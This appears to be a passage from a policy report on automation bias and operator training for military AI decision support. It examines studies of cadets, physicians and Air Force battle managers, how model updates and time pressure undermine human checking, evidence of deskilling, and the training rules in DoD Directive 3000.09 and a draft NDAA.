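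Algorithm aversion was nearly the same among cadets (44.4%) and the public (45.1%), although Kahn and colleagues had expected less of it among cadets. If half the advice was right, these figures imply that both groups rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe. More likely, the count includes people who already agreed with the adviser and so had nothing to change.

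Two groups could then have equal rates but differ in how often they accept the corrections they need. Suppose that in 100 rounds with right advice, cadets get 80 right at first and the public gets 70 right, and each group switches to the advised answer in ten. Both would score 90% for aversion, but the cadets would have accepted half of the corrections they needed (10 of 20) and the public a third (10 of 30).

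The paper also gives two sets of figures for how often people changed their answers at all. The rate is 14% for cadets and 23% for the public in its descriptive tables, but 6.5% and 11.6% in its discussion of the results. The paper breaks down only the second set by type of adviser. Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when the testing was unfinished. Whether the adviser was human or AI made no significant difference to how often they switched. The public switched about equally often however the adviser was described (11.7% against 11.4%).

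Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as a sign of "justified confidence", West Point's term for expectations that match a system's real accuracy. The response is sensible, although the well-tested advisers in the experiment were right no more often than the others. In the field, its value depends on whether somebody tested the system honestly and in similar conditions.

The experiment also favoured people who stick to their answers. The advice was right half the time, which is no better than a coin toss when there are only two answers. Anyone who could identify the aircraft better than chance would have done best by ignoring the advice, and would then have shown no automation bias. With a system that is right 90% of the time, the same habit would mean rejecting mostly good advice. The study is therefore good evidence that cadets were hard to mislead, but much weaker evidence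 that they could tell good advice from bad.

### Did training make the difference?

Defense One's news report *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) treats the difference as an effect of training. But West Point selects its students rather than admitting people at random. Among the cadets, 72% were male and 59% had a scientific or technical education, compared with 43% and 36% of the public. The cadets also attended one American academy, while the public came from nine countries.

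The surveys were also three years apart, and ChatGPT was released between them. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, which is fair. They also say that the average person's understanding of AI may not have changed much, but this is harder to accept because they themselves attribute part of the cadets' higher AI scores to greater exposure since 2022. Their third reply, that the main difference between the groups is the cadets' training, assumes what the comparison is supposed to show.

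Skill at the task is another possible explanation. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public got 52%, when guessing would give 50%. People who know the answer have less reason to accept someone else's. In the nine-country survey, people were about 1.1 percentage points less likely to switch their answer on AI advice for each additional practice round they got right. Cadets got about 1.25 more of the five practice rounds right than the public, which would explain roughly 1.4 points of the nine-point gap in the paper's tables. Skill probably explains more of the gap than that, because five rounds are a poor measure of ability, particularly for people who are mostly guessing.

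The regression on wrong advice also controls for practice scores and AI background, an index of people's knowledge of, familiarity with and use of AI. The cadets still did better, but the index did not predict who followed wrong advice. If knowledge of AI protected the cadets, people in either group who knew more about it should have made fewer of these errors. The cadets' advantage may instead come from practice in making decisions, from motivation, or from the kind of person who gets into West Point. But the index is rough and would not measure well what a cadet had learned in a good course.

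Kahn and colleagues write that they "cannot definitively prove" that training made the difference. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The experiment also tested only one half of automation bias. Participants always got advice before they could change an answer, so the experiment could not show whether they would miss a problem when the system gave no warning.

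### When people know a little about AI

The nine-country survey suggests that knowledge of AI matters, but not that more is always better. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to avoid its advice, people who know a little to rely on it too much, and people who know a lot to fall in between. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their competence.

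The results had roughly that shape. Respondents with the least AI background had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from an AI. The chance rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and dropped to 16% for those with the most. The peak was near the average level of AI background, which suggests that a typical member of the public is close to the most trusting. An officer who has read some news about AI and used a few applications may be too.

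But this curve shows only how often people changed their answers, and half of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. The downward part of the curve is also based on few people. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1, and only 25 of 9,016 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

A more relevant result for commanders in Horowitz and Kahn's survey concerns people who had done badly in practice. Among their switches that either corrected or introduced an error, the share that corrected one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. Those with more AI background were apparently better at choosing which advice to take.

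Nobody in the survey received a lesson, so we can't use the curve to predict what a lesson would do, including whether a short course would make novices too trusting. The Estonian students who read a four-minute text about ChatGPT instead became more suspicious of both right and wrong answers.

### Does professional experience help?

Medicine offers better evidence on professionals than the cadets do, who learned to recognise fictional aircraft in a few minutes. Researchers can recruit practising doctors, give them the kind of case they see at work, and plant errors in the advice at random. The researchers know the right diagnosis, and experts can grade the answers without knowing which advice each doctor saw.

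Experience generally makes doctors harder to mislead, but even very experienced doctors can be misled. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy dropped from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Unlike the initial run of correct suggestions here, an early error in the Berlin experiments taught people to keep checking.

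*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* also found that wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy more among radiography students (9.6%) than among qualified radiographers (4.3%).

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on pictures of skin. Lay people who read a language model's explanation gained 13.4 percentage points in accuracy when the AI was right and lost 21.1 when it was wrong. Those who saw only the prediction and its confidence gained 8.6 and lost 14.6. The physicians' accuracy held up even when the AI was wrong, and they gained most from the prediction without an explanation. Xu told Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while lay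 people use the explanation to form an opinion.

That explanation is plausible, but the two groups did different tasks. Lay people only had to tell a harmless mole from a melanoma. The physicians had to name the disease, and without AI their first choice was right 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. A fairer comparison is with 320 medical students who did the physicians' task. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than experienced doctors did.

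Xu and colleagues also randomly assigned people to give a diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's suggestion, which settled a question left open by the staged experiments with visual puzzles. When the AI was wrong, both lay people and physicians did worse if they had seen its suggestion first. An analyst who opens an image that already has a box and a label on it also sees the AI's suggestion first.

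Good judgment requires accepting correct advice as well as resisting misleading advice. The next table shows what doctors in two studies did when they disagreed with the AI and either they or the AI was right.

| | Doctor was wrong and adopted the AI's right answer | Doctor was right and kept the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with a chatbot | 64.3% | 64.6% |
| The same, where no citation supported the advice | 34% | 92% |
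| The same, where a citation supported it | 77% | 35% |
| Dermatologists with a decision support system | 10.0% | 85.6% |

The dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* rarely changed their minds, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong. They gave up a right answer in 14.4% of the cases where the AI contradicted it with bad advice, and adopted a right answer in only 10% of the cases where the AI corrected them. Their resistance to bad advice looks excellent if we consider only automation bias, but the figures don't show that they could tell bad advice from good. The cadets might also have resisted bad advice because they rarely changed their minds.

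Experts can also be wrong when they reject advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, when doctors disagreed with the AI, professors accepted its diagnosis in 65.8% of cases and junior residents in 79.7%. When the professors rejected it, their final diagnosis was right in only 11 of 26 cases. As the algebra of team accuracy suggests, even an expert has few good opportunities to overrule a highly accurate system.

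The chatbot figures come from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). Physicians who judged that a citation supported the chatbot's answer were far more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. This complicates the advice to show users evidence they can check. The percentages imply that about 70% of the right answers in these disagreements had a supporting citation, compared with about 48% of the wrong ones. A citation was therefore weak evidence that an answer was right, but the physicians treated it as strong evidence. The study did not assign citations at random, so the cited cases may have differed in other ways. Still, a line from a ship's manifest would help an analyst only if the analyst asked whether it established the cargo's purpose.

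### Physicians who had trained in AI

Several trials have tested doctors who had taken a course on AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. In the summer of 2025, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT that they could consult or ignore. Half got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

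Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The group with accurate recommendations scored 84.9% and the group with flawed ones 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw the same good advice. If the errors did no harm in those cases, the loss on the three flawed cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read a flawed recommendation was probably larger.

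The physicians' 20-hour course was far longer than any of the AI lessons tested for their effect on students' decisions, and it included practice in judging output. It clearly did not make the physicians immune to bad AI advice. But according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), every participant took the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. Without the training, physicians might have lost the same 14 points or far more.

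The related studies have the same gap. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial with 60 doctors, all of whom had trained in AI. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* tested general practitioners and internists before and after a course made for them, and they did better with AI after it. No group used AI without the course, so the improvement may come from the AI alone. The researchers considered adding such a group, but expected few doctors to sit through long tests without any teaching in return.

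Armed forces do not have that problem, because they can order soldiers to take a test and often cannot teach a whole intake at once. A force could choose at random who takes a course first, then test everyone on a mix of right and wrong recommendations before the rest take it. None of the military studies has done this.

A later trial tested whether adding information to the display would help trained physicians. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 of them six cases with recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT, again with errors in three. Half saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numeric rating and a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. The physicians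 who saw the extra information scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is a practical version of the warning tone in the submarine experiment, except that the warning can be wrong, because it came from other models that had to judge the recommendation without knowing the answer. The result also suggests that a better display can help even trained users, since all these physicians had already learned to evaluate a chatbot's output.

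The researchers gave both kinds of information together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. They also wrote the errors themselves, and other models may easily spot a planted error but miss one they would have made too. For a targeting system, a second network trained on the same pictures would be a poor source of warnings because it could share the first one's errors, just as three reviewers gain little from looking at the same marked image.

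### From the clinic to the chain of command

The most useful finding for armed forces is that intelligent, motivated professionals with 20 hours of AI training still followed wrong advice in their own field. There is no obvious reason to expect staff officers to do better after a similar course, and they might do worse for several reasons.

Time is one of them. The physicians had about 12 minutes for each case, whereas targeting cells and the Minab reviewers had, by rough estimates, between one and three. The physicians' cases were also complete and did not change. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials have used written cases or structured tasks, not consultations in which the doctor is still gathering information. In a battle, operators are also still gathering information, and the enemy is trying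 to mislead them.

Doctors and officers also differ in how they can check AI advice. A physician reads the case, forms an opinion and compares it with the AI's, and Xu believes this protects experienced clinicians. In a targeting cell, only the analyst can do this. The lawyer and the commander can ask for more evidence, but they have no assessment of their own to compare with the system's. Results for senior doctors therefore apply best to experienced analysts, and much less to senior officers.

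Some researchers also fear that long use of AI will erode the experience doctors gained by diagnosing patients without it.

### What soldiers and officers report about trust

Most studies of people in uniform measure how much they trust AI rather than what they do with its advice. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022) reports an experiment with 64 civilians and 65 military participants in the Netherlands. Participants watched videos of someone searching two abandoned houses while a small drone flew ahead and reported whether there was danger. In one house, the drone also said how certain it was. Halfway through each search it gave wrong advice, and for half the participants it then apologised and explained the error. Participants rated their trust before the error, after it, and at the end.

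Both groups trusted the drone more when it communicated its uncertainty. Among civilians, trust also fell less after an error if the drone had given a measure of its uncertainty, and recovered more after an apology. Kox and colleagues did not find these two effects among the military participants, and conclude that designers should take an organisation's culture into account. That is a reason to be careful with results from students, but finding a significant effect in one small group and not in another does not establish that the groups differ. Participants also could not act on the drone's advice, so the study cannot show whether more trust would have led to better or worse decisions.

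The main evidence on senior officers comes from a survey experiment in October 2023 at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers about hypothetical AI systems and randomly varied the systems' features to measure how much each one affected the answers. The officers trusted AI more when its purpose was not lethal, when it was precise, when a human kept some control, and when there was international oversight. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission.

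Lushenko argues that this contradicts earlier claims that service members defer to machines uncritically. It does show that officers have discriminating opinions about AI. But the physicians in Pakistan had presumably taken in 20 hours of warnings as well, and they still followed bad advice when the diagnosis was plausible. The questionnaire involves no recommendations that could be wrong, so an officer who favours human control when answering it may still accept nearly everything on a screen.

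Distrust may not stop officers from using a system either. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports that service members on the whole questioned the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against an opponent of similar strength. Yet Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, found that officers can approve such technologies without trusting them. An analyst lower in the chain of command sees only the approval and may reasonably infer that someone senior trusts the system.

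## Does training hold up under speed, updates and long use?

The physicians who followed bad advice despite their training had time to think, recommendations that did not change, and experience of diagnosing patients without AI. A military operator may have a minute per case, a system that changes from month to month, and years of work in which the software always gave its recommendation first, any of which can undo what a course has taught.

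### How speed limits checking

When outputs arrive faster, an operator can check a smaller share of them. Suppose a trained analyst takes 90 seconds to compare a label from the network in the earlier example with a second image, and catches 80% of the wrong labels among those checked. The network labels 90% of pictures correctly, and four-fifths of its errors are on low-sun pictures, which make up a fifth of all pictures.

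| Time per picture | Errors caught by checking pictures at random | Errors caught by checking low-sun pictures first |
|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 80% | 80% |
| 30 seconds | 27% | 67% |
| 10 seconds | 9% | 36% |

When time runs short, an analyst who has only learned to be careful loses most of the benefit of training. An analyst who has learned where the network makes mistakes keeps much more of it, but still misses almost two-thirds of the mistakes at ten seconds per picture.

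Experiments suggest that people rely on AI more when they are rushed. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2022) gave people varying amounts of time to predict students' results with an AI's help. Those with more time were better at moving away from the AI's wrong predictions. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop et al., 2024) used logic puzzles and found that time pressure changed which kinds of AI help were most useful. A routine that works in an unhurried classroom may therefore fail in a hurried operation, so some exercises should run at the pace operators will face.

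### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three short experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, solved simulated problems in Las Vegas, while software companies and a military team built AI tools to solve the same kind of problem.

In the first round, in April, the battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, reports that people with the software took a seventh of the time to decide. The software alone produced three times as many valid solutions as people did and made errors at about the same rate. Some of the speed gain may have come from practice, because everyone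 worked without the software first.

In the second round, in July, people and software each chose weapons for a set of targets. People produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, said that not all the software's plans would work, and that the errors were subtle. His example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* was a plan that relied on an infrared sensor in cloudy weather.

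The U.S. Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), is more favorable. It describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" and says that 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, and that a single correction would have raised this above 90%. The two accounts are compatible if people also produced many plans that would not have worked.

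By the third round, in September, the task was to write whole courses of action, such as one to protect a disabled Navy ship. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were usable. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were usable.

| Round | Task | People alone | Software alone | People with software |
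|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Decide which actions are possible and allowed | Baseline for comparison | Three times as many valid solutions; similar error rate | One-seventh of the decision time |
| July | Choose a weapon for a target | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in 8 seconds; 70% valid for one tool | No figure published |
| September | Write a full course of action | 19 minutes; 48% usable | Under a minute; 97% usable for the best tool | No figure published |

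The rise from 70% to 97% does not show that the software improved by that much. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* explains that each round tested a different function, and that the 97% belongs to the best of several tools. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, says in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the tool's developers had also cleaned up all the briefing data beforehand.

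The 48% also needs careful interpretation. The organisers deliberately gave participants problems outside their normal training, with about 20 pages of new material to remember, and put them under stress. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The result applies to people planning quickly in an unfamiliar field and doesn't measure how often experienced planners are wrong in their own.

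Nobody has published the figures that matter most for training, which are how often the battle managers in the later rounds spotted an unusable plan from the software and how often they discarded a good one. By the earlier formula for two-way choices, an operator can improve on a 97% system only by being more than 32 times as likely to reject a bad plan as a good one. People who could write a usable plan only half the time in that scenario probably fell far short of that ratio. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust. Using such outputs as drafts seems reasonable, provided that the user can find the parts that need fixing.

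Checking also uses up much of the time the software saves. In July the software produced plans at 400 times the human rate. If a person needs one minute to check each plan, the ten plans take a little over ten minutes, and the rate falls to about five times the human one. The sevenfold gain for people using software in April is similar. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Checking 300 solutions at a minute each would take five hours, so in practice the software has to select the few that a person sees.

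In May 2026 the Air Force connected three such tools, built by different companies, so that the output of one became the input of the next. If each tool were right 90% of the time and errors were independent, all three steps would be correct in only 73% of the final plans. An early mistake reaches the operator as part of a finished plan, where it is harder to see. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes a battle manager who completed five or six tasks in the time one used to take, but the Air Force was still analysing the data.

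Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later round but gives no speed or accuracy figures. In that round, software showed operators and developers how each trial had gone as soon as it ended, which could supply material for after-action reviews.

### When an update moves the errors

An operator's mental model describes one version of a system, and a new version can make that model wrong even if average accuracy rises. The analyst in the earlier example ignored the network in low sun, judged those pictures alone, with 75% accuracy, and accepted the network's labels on all the others. If an update fixed most of the low-sun errors but introduced new ones at midday, an analyst who kept following the same rule would ignore mostly correct labels in low sun and accept the new errors at midday.

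| | Network, low-sun pictures (20%) | Network, other pictures (80%) | Network overall | Analyst with the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 60% | 97.5% | 90% | 93% |
| After the update | 95% | 93.75% | 94% | 90% |

The network gains four percentage points, but the analyst loses three, now accepting more wrong labels at midday and rejecting correct ones in low sun. The shortcut for busy periods, checking low-sun pictures first, also stops working. With 30 seconds per picture, it used to catch 67% of the errors and now catches about 24%, slightly worse than checking at random.

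*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned over a year to trust a system's predictions about elderly patients. The developer then raises overall accuracy from 95% to 98% by replacing the system, but the new one makes errors on elderly patients, and the doctor does not know this.

The researchers propose a compatibility score to measure this risk:

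*C* = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right.

A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors. In the low-sun example the score could be as high as 0.967, so users can get worse results after an update even when the score is close to 1. The effect on users depends on whether the new errors fall where people have stopped checking.

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of an update with online workers in a simple game. A program called Marvin labelled objects as defective or not, and was right 80% of the time. Workers could accept its label, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or work out the answer themselves for no net gain. They could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. Halfway through 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%.

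Workers earned more if the update only removed errors. If it also introduced new ones, they did worse than with no update, because they had to relearn the pattern of errors. They did relearn it, but they had immediate feedback on every object and the pattern was simple enough to put into words. An analyst who hears about a wrong label weeks later, or never, would take much longer to adjust.

Ordinary retraining did not protect users from new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 cases and then on 5,000, for tasks such as predicting deaths in hospital, and got compatibility scores between 0.40 and 0.76. Those updates were drastic, and a mature military system would probably change less each time. The researchers also showed that penalising new errors during training can often prevent some of them with little loss of accuracy, though preventing nearly all of them reduces accuracy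 more.

In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) adapted updates to individual users, which improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by around 20% on average and by far more for some people. A targeting cell would have trouble using this method because two analysts could get different labels for the same picture, and their supervisor could not know what either had seen.

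Operators may not notice when an update makes a system worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system after its performance fell. It also cites Pareek and colleagues' finding that merely telling users about an update can help repair trust after failures. But repaired trust is only useful if the updated system is reliable. The analyst in the example needs a more specific notice that low-sun pictures are now reliable and midday pictures need checking. Somebody has to test the new version on both kinds of picture before anyone can write that notice.

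Agentic systems make this harder because they can change without a new version. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them, all of which agentic systems weaken. One is that the system in use is the one that was tested. An agent that stores memories and chooses its own sources may behave differently a week after testing, even if nobody has changed its code. This is now a practical problem, since in June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, which is to scan intelligence continuously and offer commanders options.

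Richard and colleagues also argue that opacity, adaptation and delegation between agents weaken the operator's mental model and leave less time to intervene. They did not assess methods for testing supervision, partly because operators can calibrate their reliance only against a known level of performance. They propose that test results should expire under defined conditions, with a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. Training certificates could likewise lapse when tests show that a new version makes errors in different situations, and the operator would then take a short new test.

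### Bainbridge's argument about lost practice

Operators lose skills over long use of an automated system, even if the system never changes. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, explains why. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which includes taking over when the machine fails. But people keep a skill by using it, and the automation now does the everyday work that used to provide the practice. Failures also tend to happen in unusual conditions, so operators whose skills have weakened must handle situations that require more skill than their old job did.

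The first supervisors of an automated plant may cope well because they once ran it by hand, which their successors never did. Early results are therefore a poor guide to how later operators will perform. A force that introduces AI this year, for example, tests it with analysts who learned to read images without it.

Bainbridge also argued that when a machine makes decisions better or faster than people can, its supervisor cannot follow each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Her remedies included regular manual work and simulator practice. She warned that nobody can simulate a fault they have not foreseen, so operators also need general strategies. She thought the most reliable systems may require the most training, because their operators get the least practice at intervening.

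Much can depend on the analyst's unaided skill. In the low-sun example, if the analyst's own accuracy on those pictures falls from 75% to 60% after years of accepting labels, the analyst no longer improves on the original network, even while remembering exactly where it is weak.

### Evidence of lost skill

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI to mark possible growths in late 2021. The centres used the AI only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

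Before doctors began using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Once they had begun using it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without it. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The rate with AI in the second period was 25.3%, also lower than the earlier rate without it, though that difference was not significant after adjustment.

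The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes during the same period could explain the result. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 and that busier doctors may find less. Osmani also doubted that people with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that more patients came from the waiting list because Poland suspended its screening programme. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they were highest to begin with, which could be partly because those initial rates were high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

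Loss of practice is a doubtful explanation for the decline. The doctors did 648 examinations without AI in the second period, more than four-fifths as many as in the first, so they were still practising. If the AI caused the decline, it more likely did so by changing how they examined patients. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such support become less motivated and less focused when working without it.

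*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later trial, found no loss of skill among 13 Norwegian doctors. The researchers followed them through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured how often a doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres.

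| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), which makes a loss as large as the Polish one (0.69) unlikely. The less experienced doctors could have lost some skill without it showing in their results, because they were still learning during the trial. Three of them also did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

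Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. According to the Norwegian paper, the results may differ because the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had gone back to working without it. Any decline may therefore be temporary. That would be good news for a force that retires a system, but less so for one whose analysts use AI every day and lose it suddenly when an enemy jams the network.

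The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that clinicians had lost skills. Neither colonoscopy study tested whether doctors became worse at catching the AI's mistakes, which is the skill a supervisor needs most. Both were also too short to test Bainbridge's prediction about people who never learned the job by hand.

### Can a course repair the job of approving outputs?

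One response to these problems is that limiting a supervisor to approving outputs is a design fault. Ohlund described such a role to SIGNAL Media as "human-on-the-loop", in which the computer makes, sorts and ranks the recommendations and the person "will then just make some final decisions". Someone in that job gets no practice at planning, sees only the options the software has chosen, and may not have time to examine them. Richard and colleagues write, as Hawley had argued about Patriot, that nobody can assume there is human oversight just because an operator is present.

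The argument is convincing where the operator has neither time nor independent evidence. A course can't teach a person to check 300 plans in a minute, or to notice clouds that appear nowhere on the display. Operators could learn to ask for the weather, but adding it to the display would serve just as well.

The claim is less convincing when applied to every supervisor. The Berlin experiments suggest that practice with failures can keep people checking when the job allows it, though two hours of careful checking doesn't show that people would keep it up through a two-year posting. Recurrent training is a sensible precaution, and it should take place after system updates rather than at fixed intervals.

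Manual practice has a good rationale but weaker evidence. Analysts could judge a small share of pictures before the network's label appears, which would exercise their skill and show supervisors whether it was fading. The Polish result suggests that alternating between assisted and unassisted work may not be enough to keep people attentive, so instructors would have to measure performance on the unassisted pictures as well as schedule them.

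Limits on tempo address the problem most directly. If each check takes 90 seconds, a cell of 20 people can check 800 nominations an hour, and a commander could forbid it to accept more. That would mean fewer strikes or more analysts. The United States had this choice in the opening days of the Iran war, when it set the timing of its attack and the number of targets to strike at once.

A crew facing ballistic missiles has no such choice, because the enemy sets the pace. The important decision in that case comes earlier, when a commander selects the automatic mode and its firing limits. The F-18 shootdown showed that training for that decision has to teach what each mode will do.

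## What training do the rules require, and what is delivered?

US policy already requires some of this training. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that select and engage targets by themselves and weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected. It requires the armed services to set up training that ensures operators and commanders understand the functions and limits of a system's autonomy, including when an enemy interferes with it. The services must also certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities and in the doctrine and tactics for using it.

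The duty to understand the system covers commanders, but the certificate covers only operators and records that they had the training. The directive sets no hours, no pass mark and no test in which the system is wrong. The training is meant to let operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but that phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), which makes it hard to read the certificate as a promise about performance. Kahn defends the wording as a deliberate choice that covers every kind of system and leaves people responsible for all of them. The phrase is therefore a reasonable principle for assigning responsibility, but an examiner could not use it to decide whether an operator should fail.

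The directive sets stricter requirements for some new weapons. Before a service fields one, three senior officials must verify that its training, doctrine and controls "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgment, and that operators and commanders use the training. This review applies only to autonomous weapons, and several kinds are exempt, including systems that defend bases or crewed vessels against sudden attacks while an operator supervises. Patriot and Aegis in their automatic modes seem to fit this exemption, so the only review that requires a demonstration does not cover the kind of weapon whose crews made the best-documented mistakes. The ordinary training duties still apply to these systems. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

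If a weapon's algorithms change substantially, it may need a new review, and the service must test later changes to make sure that safety features still work. Operators do not have to requalify. The service only has to review its training "periodically", which could mean after every update or every few years.

The directive also calls for technology that relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain. This makes people responsible for explaining the system and does not require the system to give reasons for each output. The directive's definition of failure includes human error and faulty interaction between person and machine, so a test office could count a crew's acceptance of a false label as a failure of the weapon system under the current rules.

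### Where decision support falls outside

The directive applies only to weapon systems. This boundary is awkward because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that points out possible targets to an operator or ranks the targets selected. Software that marks a vehicle as a launcher is covered if it is part of a weapon, but probably not if it runs in a separate program such as Maven, even when analysts use that program to plan strikes. The directive defines an "operator" as someone who operates a platform or weapon system, which describes a Patriot crew member much better than an intelligence analyst. The analyst who gave a chatbot the Chinese ship's manifest clearly did not meet that definition.

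The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI call for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, whether or not it is part of a weapon, but they too set no test for that understanding.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing the gap by treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system, with doctrine and training to match. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* instead recommends tightening the existing definitions, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. A wider definition would cover the analysts, but it could also apply rules written for missiles to software as simple as a searchable map.

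A May subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* avoids that problem by naming the software separately. The Pentagon would have to write policy for AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about using force, including software for developing targets and matching weapons to them. The policy would have to require training for people in proportion to the risk. That would cover the analyst, the weaponeer and the planner, and perhaps the commander. The Pentagon would have a year to decide what the training consists of.

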